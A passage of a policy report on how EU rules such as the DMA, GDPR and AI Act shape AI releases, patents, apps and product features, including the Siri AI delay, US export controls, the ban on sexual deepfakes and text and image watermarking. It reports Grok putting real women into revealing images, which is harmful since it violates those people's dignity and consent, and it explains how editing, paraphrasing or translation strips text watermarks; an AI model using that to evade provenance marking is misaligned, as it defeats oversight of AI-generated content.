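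Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the decision to hold back Siri AI "is Apple's and Apple's only". PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*, citing Reuters, reports that he said nothing in the DMA prevented Apple from launching new products. He said Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months from its interoperability duties instead of looking for a way to comply, and he called the exemption "not an option".

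Regnier is right that the DMA does not ban Siri AI, and Apple is right that it could not launch the product on the terms it wanted. Under Apple's plan, Siri could have used the new functions for up to 18 months before rivals had equal access, and the interoperability duty exists to prevent such a head start. The two sides disagree about whether Apple could have built a safe connection for rivals sooner. Outsiders cannot judge this without the technical proposals, which Apple says it gave the Commission six months earlier.

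Which devices have Siri AI is better evidence of the cause than either side's statements. Europeans have been able to use it on a Mac since September, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*, a November 2026 article on the German site iphone-ticker.de. The GDPR and the AI Act apply equally to Macs and iPhones, so neither can explain why Siri AI is missing from iPhones in the EU, but the DMA can. Apple Watches in the EU also lack Siri AI, probably because they depend on an iPhone. Language is not the obstacle either, at least in France, since Siri AI already supports French, according to Clubic's *Siri AI va pouvoir agir dans toutes vos applications*. In November Apple was still describing its talks with the EU as constructive, and it had no launch date.

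The Siri AI delay is therefore not evidence about the effects of the GDPR or the AI Act, although headlines often attribute such delays to "EU regulation". The DMA may also partly explain Google's absence, since Google is a gatekeeper too and will soon have to give rival assistants on Android more access. But the DMA cannot explain why Tasks is missing in Switzerland or Nigeria.

The Digital Services Act could also delay assistants inside social networks and search engines. It requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of a new function before they introduce it, if it is likely to have a critical effect on matters such as illegal content or the protection of minors. In 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok for skipping this assessment before it launched an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU. None of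 the four companies has publicly blamed this law for the absence of its assistant.

### Legal caution, scarce computing power or political pressure

Companies have good reason to be legally cautious about these assistants, which can draw on past conversations, connected apps, the user's location and websites where the user is logged in. An inbox also contains messages from people who never agreed to let an assistant read them, and it may reveal someone's illness or religion. Regulators have explained in some detail how the GDPR applies to training a model, but they have said much less about how it applies to an agent that reads and answers other people's messages. A company might launch its models in Europe without delay and still hesitate to launch its agents there, as happened in 2026.

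Limited computing power is a serious alternative explanation, because agents need a lot of it. Muse and dots each work on a cloud computer and keep working after the user closes the app. A company with too few chips would limit such a product to some customers, and Google and OpenAI both began with paying subscribers. A shortage could explain the European wait for dots, since OpenAI opened them to Europe on the same day it extended them to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide.

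Google has given Tasks free to hundreds of millions of people while refusing it to paying subscribers in Europe. A company rationing chips would serve its paying customers first, so rationing does not explain Google's choices.

Companies may also delay a release because the product has faults. The Paypers cites a Reuters report from the week before Muse's British launch, in which Meta employees complained that the app had sent a message with random bank balances. Meta has reportedly fixed the bug behind most of the problems. Under the GDPR, a fault like this could also be a reportable data breach, which makes it hard to separate concerns about product quality from legal caution.

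Many European policymakers suspect that companies delay products to turn the public against EU rules, as Lagercrantz reported during an earlier wave of delays. Apple's conduct gives the suspicion some support. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the delay less remarkable than the unusually sharp press release, in which Apple tried to blame Brussels early. Withholding Siri AI also costs Apple little as long as Europeans keep buying iPhones, so the company could wait to see whether the Commission gives way.

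Political pressure is a poor explanation for Google's delay. A company that wanted voters to blame Brussels would say so publicly, and Google has said nothing. It is also a poor explanation for OpenAI's delay, because OpenAI brought dots to Europe within three months without any change in the law. Apple may have wanted to influence lawmakers and also faced a real legal obstacle. The Mac version suggests that the obstacle exists, and the press release suggests that Apple was happy to publicise it.

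Earlier delays mostly ended without a change in the law. Apple kept its first set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, off European iPhones in 2024, blaming the DMA then too, and launched them there in the spring of 2025. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, started in the United States in May 2024 and reached the first EU countries the following March. Meta AI took eighteen months to reach the EU. Věra Jourová, then a European Commissioner, told Lagercrantz that new technology might come to Europe "one, two months, half a year later" than elsewhere, which she considered acceptable for the sake of safety. Several delays have lasted two or three times as long as that half-year. Stan (2026) noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple had set no date this time.

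### When Washington restricts access

In 2026 the US government also became an obstacle to European access. Companies had begun offering some models only to organisations they selected, through "trusted-access" programmes. GovAI cites GPT 5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Anthropic's Claude Mythos as examples, but does not treat them as delays of public models because most Americans could not use them either.

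The US Commerce Department then applied export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to models already in use. Anthropic had to withdraw the widely available Claude Fable and the trusted-access Mythos from 12 June to 1 July 2026, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and to let officials approve access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

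GovAI concluded that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. The evidence is a few episodes within one month, compared with 56 regulatory cases over eight years, but each episode involved one of the strongest models available, while the regulatory cases include many minor releases. European companies also have fewer ways around an export control. A lab can try to satisfy the Irish regulator by adding an objection form or removing data from its training set, but changing its product for Europeans may not satisfy a US department that objects to foreigners having the model.

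This possibility worries the EU as well. In findings published by the European Commission, experts who advised the AI Office described less capable models as an imperfect substitute for frontier models developed overseas. They recommended that the EU use assets such as its market size and regulatory strength as leverage to secure access to frontier models. This leverage works on labs that want European customers, but it has less effect on the Commerce Department, which has no European sales to lose.

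## Patents and market entry after the GDPR

When the GDPR leads a company to abandon a research project or a founder not to start a business, the loss doesn't appear in release records. Economists look for such losses in large datasets on patents, apps, investment and cloud computing. Several have concluded that the GDPR reduced innovation or changed its direction, but a recent paper from the London School of Economics (LSE) found no sign that it suppressed innovation.

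### Comparing groups before and after a law

Almost all of these researchers use difference-in-differences, according to *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein's February 2026 review of the field. This method compares a group that the law affects with one that it affects little or not at all, before and after the law takes effect. The numbers in this example are invented.

| AI patents a year | Before the GDPR | After the GDPR | Growth |
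|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that sell mostly in the EU | 100 | 150 | 50% |
| Similar firms that sell mostly elsewhere | 200 | 320 | 60% |

Patenting rose by half in the first row, but that doesn't show that the GDPR did no harm. The method uses the second row to estimate what would have happened without the law. At 60% growth, the firms selling in the EU would have filed 160 patents. They filed 150, so the estimated effect is a loss of 10 patents, or about 6%. Some researchers instead report the difference between the growth rates, which here is 10 percentage points.

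The calculation assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the law. Researchers cannot observe this, but they can check whether the groups grew at the same rate in earlier years. If the firms selling in the EU had already been growing ten points more slowly, the estimated effect would be zero.

The comparison group of American firms must also be unaffected by the law, but the GDPR applies to firms anywhere that serve customers in Europe. If American firms also drop projects because of it, the gap between the groups shrinks and the estimate is too low. If they take up projects that European firms abandon, each of those projects lowers the European count and raises the American one, so the estimate is too high.

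One way around this is to measure how exposed firms are to the GDPR. Frey and Presidente's *The GDPR effect* used trade data to calculate the share of output that each industry in each country sold to the EU, then compared firms with high and low shares before and after 2018. The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% while their sales did not fall. This suggests that the GDPR raised their costs without driving customers away.

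### Fewer AI patents, or different ones

A law can change the direction of research without changing the amount. When an input becomes more expensive, firms look for techniques that need less of it, which economists call directed technical change. Carbon pricing, for example, has moved patenting from combustion engines towards cleaner technology. The GDPR makes personal data more expensive to use, so it might push AI research towards methods that need less data.

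Evidence from China on firms that gained access to more data also supports the idea. Yang and Yuchtman (2020) studied facial-recognition firms with government contracts, some of which gave access to far more state data than others. The firms that got more data later produced more software for both commercial customers and the government.

Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) tested the idea in *Data-Biased Innovation*, an Oxford Martin School working paper, using patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021. They sorted AI techniques by how much data each needs. They classed deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, as data-intensive. The data-saving group included systems that follow hand-written rules and methods that reuse a model trained for another task.

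Over the 2010s, patent applicants moved towards data-intensive methods. After 2018, those more exposed to the EU market moved somewhat away from them. The change came mainly from applicants based in the EU, who increased data-saving patents by 1.6 percentage points and reduced data-intensive ones by 1.5, according to passages of the paper that appear in the blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* Martin and von Grafenstein put the fall in EU firms' total AI patenting at 1.1%. They also note that American companies kept a wide lead in data-saving patents, the field the GDPR was supposed to favour in Europe.

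These effects are small, and the measure is crude. A patented system that finds cracks in steel may need millions of photographs, none of them showing a person. It counts as data-intensive, but the GDPR hardly affects it. Including such patents probably makes the law's effect on those that depend on personal data look smaller than it was.

*Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) compared whole countries, counting the AI patents of each one's firms, universities and other bodies. It dated the effect from the announcement of the GDPR instead of from May 2018. Countries under the GDPR had 10.8% fewer AI patents than the comparison implied they would have had without it, according to the Bay Area Council's *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*. The council, a Californian business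 association, says the researchers controlled for earlier AI patents, economic growth and population.

Yoon and colleagues also found that the loss was larger in countries that score high on uncertainty avoidance, a cultural measure of how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity. This makes sense if inventors are reacting to a law that leaves much to interpretation. The loss was also larger where people accept unequal power and think long-term, and smaller in countries that score high on individualism, "masculinity" (roughly, competitiveness) and indulgence.

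The cultural results are weaker than they look. The scores use the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, the first four of which he based on 1968–1973 surveys of IBM employees. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge later work suggesting that individualism and acceptance of unequal power are opposite ends of one scale, and that indulgence and long-term thinking are too. If so, several of their six results repeat each other.

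*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis by Rydfors, compared AI patents from Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those from Canada and Israel between 2011 and 2021. It found no statistically significant effect on the total number of AI patents and no significant shift towards data-saving methods. With only five countries, an effect as small as the one the Oxford researchers reported would be hard to detect.

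### The LSE paper and its 2% figure

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, an LSE discussion paper, reject the view that European rules hold back research. They find that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research and development spending as a share of economic output.

The 2% is weak evidence about the GDPR because the study did not measure data protection. Tomić and Dragičević compared 33 countries between 2005 and 2023, using an OECD index of how each country regulates its product markets in general. The estimate is also imprecise, with a range from −4% to almost 10%, and it is not a share of a total, because the shares they assign to their six factors add up to about 155%. The result does suggest that differences in general market regulation matter much less than fragmented capital markets, the mix of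 industries and public research funding.

Their figures for research spending over time are more useful. The gap in research intensity widened gradually from 0.82 percentage points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023, with no jump around 2018. The GDPR is therefore unlikely to have had a large, sudden effect on the whole economy. But the total also includes spending on drugs, cars and aircraft, which could hide a fall in AI research.

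To test the GDPR's own effect, Tomić and Dragičević counted applications to the European Patent Office in computer security and cryptography. Between 2015–17 and 2019–22, applications grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States, leaving the EU about 17% below the level it would have reached at the American growth rate. But among patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, a common sign of valuable inventions, the EU grew faster, by 70.9% compared with 44.2% in the United States.

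This filter may partly measure geography, since a team from Paris, Brussels and Cologne passes it but a team from Boston, Chicago and Seattle does not. This would not matter if the share of cross-border teams stayed constant, but any other cause of closer European collaboration would appear as an improvement in patent quality.

They also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier record resembles the EU's. For this test the mix was 70% United States and 30% Japan. After 2018, the real EU's share of security and cryptography patents fell 4.6 percentage points below the synthetic EU's. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the exercise for eleven other countries, treating each as if it had adopted the GDPR. The EU ranked third of twelve, which gives a probability of 0.25, far above the usual 0.05 threshold. With only twelve in the comparison,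 though, the lowest possible probability is one in twelve, or 0.083, so even the largest effect would have missed the threshold.

Tomić and Dragičević stress that EU patenting never fell in absolute terms. But patenting also grew in the invented example, by 50%, even though the firms had 10 fewer patents than they would have had without the law. Tomić and Dragičević also concede that security patents may not have been growing in parallel before the GDPR.

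The AI figures look better for Europe, with core AI patents growing by 97.9% in the EU and 78.6% in the United States. However, these growth rates compare the average for 2016–20 with 2021 alone, when the AI Act was only a proposal. The earlier period includes years before and after the GDPR took effect, so the comparison cannot show what either law did to AI research.

### Why the patent studies disagree

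| Researchers | Outcome | Comparison group | Finding on the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | AI patents, sorted by need for data | Applicants less exposed to the EU market | Small shift to data-saving methods, fewer AI patents in the EU |
| Yoon and colleagues | AI patents per country | Countries outside the GDPR | 10.8% fewer |
| Rydfors | AI patents in three EU countries | Canada and Israel | No significant effect |
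| Tomić and Dragičević | Security and cryptography patents | United States, rest of the world | Slower growth, reversed for international patents |

The last row, unlike the other three, concerns security technology. Companies need this technology to comply with the GDPR, so one would expect the law to encourage patents for it. These patents could increase even if AI research declined. Martin and von Grafenstein report that Frey and Presidente found something similar across the economy, with more patents for compliance technology but no change in the total.

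The three AI rows can differ because researchers do not agree on what an AI patent is. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) compared four ways of identifying AI patents and found that conclusions about how fast AI grows and how widely industries use it depended heavily on which method was chosen.

According to the Oxford paper, Chinese universities file 86% of the AI patents that universities file worldwide, and Chinese government bodies file 54% of those from government bodies. If an international comparison group includes these applicants, a Chinese state programme can make it look as if the GDPR caused Europe to fall behind.

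Companies knew the text of the GDPR two years before it applied in 2018. If they changed their research plans early, a researcher who starts counting in 2018 puts part of their reaction in the "before" period and underestimates the effect.

The Oxford design seems the most convincing of the four because it compares applicants by their exposure to the EU and measures AI directly. It supports a modest change in direction and a small loss of AI patents in the EU. The 10.8% estimate is harder to trust because many countries started national AI programmes in the same years.

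### New apps, start-ups and cloud computing

The largest estimated effect of the GDPR is on smartphone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so the missing apps included some that people would have used.

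Janßen and colleagues think that the GDPR affected app developers everywhere, and they acknowledge that they had no unaffected group to compare with. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, offer the simpler explanation that Google was cleaning up its store. In December 2017 Google announced minimum technical standards for apps, and it was removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day at the end of March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no comparable drop. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of Play Store revenue.

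Their reply is persuasive about the apps that disappeared but less so about the fall in new ones. Janßen and colleagues found that new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, from roughly 200,000 a quarter, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. The GDPR plausibly had some effect on new apps, but a worldwide fall of half seems too large to attribute to a European law. In the researchers' own survey of 650 German developers, only one in eleven had decided against launching a finished app. The survey missed developers who had already given up, so the true share may be higher.

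Venture capital, the money investors put into start-ups in return for shares, also weakened in the EU relative to the United States. According to research summarised by Martin and von Grafenstein, the EU had 22% to 25% fewer deals a month after May 2018 than American and earlier trends implied, and the average deal was up to a third smaller. American investors drew back most, particularly from young companies that relied on data. Total venture capital in the EU still grew until 2021, so these declines are relative to a boom in the United States.

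The same boom makes figures on cloud computing hard to interpret. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a global cloud provider and found that after the GDPR, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American firms. Martin and von Grafenstein object that the largest drop was among manufacturers, which probably use less personal data than software or service firms. They think much of the difference reflects the American surge in AI investment, which began around 2018.

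The GDPR also created demand for software that companies could use to track consent and map their data. Several start-ups selling it reached valuations above $1 billion, and most of the successful ones are American.

Frontier labs may have gained from the obstacles facing smaller competitors. Frey and colleagues found that established firms strengthened their position in AI patenting. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a related result from California. After a 2018 privacy law restricted trade in personal data there, voice-assistant firms with large stores of their own customers' data did better and invested more. Google and Meta have billions of users, whereas a new company has to get its data from someone else. A law that makes this harder weakens the competitors that might otherwise force a large lab to change its plans.

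### Do frontier labs owe their data-saving methods to privacy law?

Frontier labs use several techniques that privacy law might be expected to encourage, including training on synthetic data, which consists of artificial examples generated by a program. A hospital can train software on invented patient records that follow the same statistical patterns as real ones. A frontier lab can have one model write thousands of mathematics problems, keep those whose answers a computer can verify, and train the next model on them. The GDPR can still apply to synthetic data, because a model that has memorised someone's details may reproduce them in the examples it generates.

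Learning from few examples is another such technique. In transfer learning, a developer adapts a model trained on a large general dataset to a new task using a small dataset. Large language models can often do a new task after seeing two or three examples in the user's request. The customer needs very little data, but only because the lab has already trained the model on an enormous amount of text. A patent examiner could reasonably class the customer's method as data-saving, even though it depends on some of the most data-intensive research there is.

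Federated learning trains a model without pooling the data. Each phone or hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only its parameter changes to a central server, which averages them. This works well for a keyboard that learns to predict words from private messages, but poorly for frontier training, because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly over very fast connections and the lab already has copies of the web pages it wants to use.

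Privacy law explains little of the labs' interest in synthetic data. The training data they generate is largely mathematics, code and worked reasoning, which contain few personal details. They need it because people have written a limited number of good solutions to hard problems, and paying experts to write more is expensive. If the GDPR were the main reason, labs would mostly replace the data that cause legal trouble, such as private conversations and posts about named people.

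The United States leads in data-saving patents although it has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. This lead and the market for privacy technology both suggest that regulation is not the only reason companies adopt these techniques. Martin and von Grafenstein observe that synthetic data is the only technique for analysing restricted data that has sold well, while others, including computing on encrypted data, have struggled. Synthetic data is also the only one of these techniques that helps companies that have too little data, regardless of legal restrictions.

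The GDPR may still affect labs in ways that patent counts would not clearly show. It may influence which personal details a lab removes or replaces with invented ones, a practice regulators have encouraged, and it may be why some labs study unlearning.

### Years and companies missing from the data

The Oxford data end in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded, one year before ChatGPT appeared and two years before xAI was founded. The patents therefore reflect how companies reacted to the GDPR before the Italian order against ChatGPT and the Irish talks with Meta. Martin and von Grafenstein found no estimates for the years after about 2021 and warn that the effects may build up over time.

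Patents are also a poor record of what frontier labs do. Google files many, but OpenAI and Anthropic file few and protect much of their work by keeping it secret. Patents also don't record decisions such as leaving Europeans' posts out of a training set.

More recent data would not solve the problem, because a difference-in-differences study needs many similar companies, some of which the law doesn't cover. There are only a few frontier labs, and the leading American ones all sell in Europe.

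## Bans, labels and high-risk uses: changes visible in products

Finished products are easier to check than patent data, which stop before ChatGPT appeared and miss whatever labs keep secret. Anyone can test whether an image generator will undress a photograph, run a saved picture through a free detector, or read what a lab's terms forbid. Among the AI Act's risk tiers, the transparency duties have changed frontier labs' products most clearly. The bans mostly followed changes companies had already made. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and so far they seem to have influenced contracts more than software.

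### Inferring emotions at work and at school

The ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions has applied since February 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* notes that it covers systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. A call centre therefore may not use software that scores its agents' irritation from their voices, but it may use the same software on its customers if it tells them. Software that searches staff emails for signs of frustration falls outside the ban because text is not biometric data.

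The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools has led to little visible change in the labs' products, partly because frontier labs did not sell emotion scoring for offices. Microsoft had withdrawn emotion inference from its face-analysis service in 2022, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. A voice assistant may lawfully pick up a user's tone at home, but an employer may not use that ability to rate staff. A lab can hardly build that distinction into a model, so it puts it into the contract. The usage policies that OpenAI introduced in October 2025 forbid customers to infer emotions in workplaces and educational settings except for medical or safety reasons, which is almost exactly the AI Act's rule. The policies apply worldwide, so a company in Texas that uses OpenAI's models is contractually bound by nearly the same ban. Outsiders cannot see how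 strictly OpenAI enforces the clause.

### Sexual images of real people

The ban followed a scandal over AI-generated sexual images. Around New Year 2026, X users found that Grok would edit photos of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or less. X first restricted image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened its own under the Digital Services Act later that month.

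The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus did not ban such images. Legislators added the ban during negotiations, which ended in a political agreement in May 2026, so it cannot explain what X changed in January. So many authorities acted within a few days that outsiders cannot tell which of them prompted X's changes, or whether public anger alone would have been enough.

Under the ban, a provider that loosened its filters to attract users would now risk the AI Act's highest fines if its system predictably produced such images. Gameblog's *L'Europe impose mercredi deux règles aux IA comme ChatGPT et Claude* (2026) reports that the depicted person's consent must be free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. An app can hardly obtain that from a woman whose photograph a stranger has uploaded.

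Kromix, an app made only to generate fake nude images of people, disappeared from Apple's App Store in August 2026, after the EU had adopted the ban but before it applied. French criminal law already punished people who distribute such images, with up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, or three years and €75,000 if they use an online service. The AI Act instead punishes the company that sells the tool. Apple could also have removed the app under its own store rules, so the timing alone does not show that the new ban had an effect. Both new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, too recently for any enforcement.

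### How the marks work, and how they fail

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*). Companies mainly use signed metadata for files and statistical watermarks for text, images and sound.

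Signed metadata is a note stored in the same file as the picture. The usual standard is C2PA, developed by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). The program that makes the image calculates a short code from its contents, adds a statement such as which tool made it, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use a public key to confirm that nobody has altered the statement or moved it to a different picture. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) contrasts this assurance with the statistical evidence that a watermark provides, but notes that a user can easily remove the whole note before posting the image. Users can also lose it accidentally by taking a screenshot or converting the file, and social networks often strip metadata from uploads. A missing signature therefore doesn't show how an image was made.

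A statistical watermark is part of the content, so it survives copying. For text, the best-known method is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, and Claude uses a version of it. A language model usually has several acceptable next words, such as "grey" or "overcast" after "The weather today was cold and", and the software normally picks one at random. With SynthID-Text, the software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and scores each one using a secret key and the few preceding words. A kind of knockout tournament then favours the candidates with high scores. A detector with the same key recalculates the scores of a finished text and checks whether their average is unusually high.

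Watermarks are easier to detect in longer text. Suppose a detector scores each word either 0 or 1, and the average is about 0.5 in human-written text and 0.6 in watermarked text. Over 25 words, chance typically moves the average by about 0.1, as much as the watermark does, so the detector cannot reliably tell the two apart. Over 400 words, chance moves the average by only about 0.025, a quarter of the watermark's effect.

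The mark is also weak where the model has little choice. Only one word correctly completes the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, so the key cannot affect the choice, and much computer code is similar. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it recognised 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. On code it did little better than guessing, and between a quarter and a third of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.

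Editing weakens a text watermark more than the number of changed words suggests, because each word's score also depends on the words before it. If it depends on the previous four, one changed word can spoil five scores, and changing a tenth of the words can spoil up to half of them. OpenAI tested its text watermark, textGrain, on passages of 400 tokens, or about 300 words. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* that detection fell from 92% to 66% when the testers replaced one word in ten with a synonym, and to 17% when they replaced up to a quarter. Paraphrasing with a second model also greatly weakens the watermark, and translating the text with another tool removes it.

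Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of about 300 words, of which students wrote 8,000 and ChatGPT wrote 2,000. A detector with a 1% error rate wrongly flags 80 of the students' own essays. If the students who used ChatGPT replaced a quarter of the words, the detector catches 340 of their essays. Almost one in five flagged essays is then a student's own work. Spelling corrections also complicate the result, because a watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

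### Who marks images

Rijsbosch and colleagues counted how many image generators marked their output as AI-generated before the AI Act required it. They chose 50 widely used systems from Google results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They examined the saved files with detection tools and read the companies' documentation.

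Of the 50 systems studied, 19 (38%) added a machine-readable mark to their images, though five of those marked only some of them. Twelve systems used metadata, which is the easiest mark to lose. Nine put a visible label on the image, but five of these let users remove it, for instance by paying, so four (8%) had a permanent label.

Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, marked their images, but only 11 of the other 40 systems did. Some developers of freely available models include a watermarking program, but the researchers could not find the watermark in images from many apps built on those models. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover the marking duty, so these apps must comply too. Only three of the 40 systems that the researchers found outside Hugging Face had a provider in an EU country, which will make enforcement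 harder.

The study is a baseline for judging the law because it predates the duty by more than a year. It also shows that most of the large developers marked images voluntarily. OpenAI began adding signed metadata to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. Other labels on AI content also predate the duty. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) mentions TikTok's labels, which the company says it has added to more than three billion videos, and Meta's "AI Info" notices on Facebook and Instagram. The companies may have been preparing for the AI Act, but they also had to consider elections, advertisers and public concern about deepfakes.

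When Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ChatGPT, its images carried only C2PA metadata. OpenAI says that images from ChatGPT, Codex and its programming interface (API) now also carry Google's SynthID watermark, so that some signal remains if the metadata is lost. Article 50(2) calls for this kind of robustness, although OpenAI also presents the change as part of its wider work on tracing the origin of content.

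### Text watermarks in Europe and elsewhere

Text watermarking gives stronger evidence that the AI Act changed a product. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, its reasons included that people could get around the watermark, that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at scale, and that detection would place the greatest burden on non-native speakers who rely on AI to write. In October 2026 the company presented a text watermark called textGrain, which OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes as a response to the AI Act. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that the watermark is on by default only for text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU. Business customers who use the API can switch it on for some models anywhere in the world.

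OpenAI's explanation alone would be weak evidence, because a company has reason to blame a law for a feature its users dislike. Its conduct supports the explanation, since it adopted a technique it had earlier declined to release and made that technique the default only where the law requires it. The chat-history switch of 2023 was harder to attribute to regulation because OpenAI offered it to everyone.

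Anthropic, by contrast, watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to a region, according to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The document also names the AI Act as the reason for the watermark. A user in Chicago therefore gets marked text because of a European law, and has no setting to turn it off.

Limiting a text watermark to one region is hard partly because text produced in one place may be read in another. Claude reaches customers through Anthropic's own products, its API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and an American company may use Claude to write for readers in Paris, which brings the output under the AI Act. OpenAI avoided much of this difficulty by marking only the output of its own products in the EU and leaving the choice to API customers, who may have marking duties of their own. That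 fits the expectation of Siegmann and Anderljung, who saw only a modest chance that labels would spread. Anthropic's choice may be temporary, since the company says it will continue to look at other approaches.

Customers outside Europe also have to accept the changed product, and some of Anthropic's objected. Business newspapers reported that users were cancelling subscriptions, according to Nemecek and colleagues. A tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The most common complaint was that the watermark would make Claude's code worse. In Nemecek and colleagues' experiment, watermarking made no measurable difference to Gemma's code, but the share of Llama's programs that passed their tests fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. The watermark changed both models' prose no more than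 a different random starting point did. OpenAI launched its narrower version two months after the protests, but nothing public shows that they influenced its decision.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark since | August 2026 | November 2026 | 2024 |
| Where text carries it by default | Worldwide | EU, in ChatGPT and Codex | Gemini consumer products |
| Marks on images | Signed metadata | Signed metadata and SynthID | SynthID |
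| Who may use the text detector | Selected organisations, such as regulators, media, researchers and some business customers | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves | Public detection tool for SynthID |

Google's text watermarks are poor evidence of the AI Act's effect, because the company introduced them in Gemini two years before the Act's labelling duty began.

### Can outsiders verify the marks?

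Anyone can check an image for signed metadata, and several companies offer free tools for this, but finding a watermark in text normally requires the company's key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tries to determine from outside the company whether Claude's text carries the watermark that Anthropic describes. It uses a published test that asks a model to copy a phrase ending in a certain string of digits and then choose one of four words, such as the names of fruits. A watermark should push the choice in the same direction whenever the same digits come before it.

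The test found no watermark in ten setups, although Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 marks its text. Desyatirikov then showed on a small open model how this could happen. SynthID-Text does not mark a choice if the same preceding words have already occurred, because repeating the pattern would distort the text. If the software also counts words in the user's request, it treats the copied digits as a repetition and leaves unmarked the text that the test examines.

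Desyatirikov redesigned the test so that the model had to assemble a 40-digit number itself. Fable's choices now depended strongly on the digits, while those of two Claude models without the watermark hardly did. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. This broke a rule he had set in advance, so he declared the result inconclusive. An open model with no watermark showed an effect as large as Fable's. When Anthropic later began watermarking the two Claude models, one of them showed the same pattern without refusing any requests, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

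Ordinary customers have to take the company's word if even a specialist needs thousands of requests to reach an uncertain answer. They also have to trust the company on privacy. Anthropic says nobody can trace a watermark to a person or an organisation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source by checking which key fits, and that no outside test would reveal this. They found no evidence that any company does so, and they recommend independent audits of how companies manage their keys.

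In June 2026 the Commission published a code of practice on marking AI-generated content, separate from the one for general-purpose models. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply, while other companies have to demonstrate that their own methods are good enough. Desmarais notes that there is no clear legal benchmark for how well a watermark must work. OpenAI therefore cannot know whether catching 66% of lightly edited texts is sufficient. Interoperability is the requirement furthest from being met, as no tool can yet read all the companies' marks, according to Gameblog.

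### High-risk uses and the terms of service

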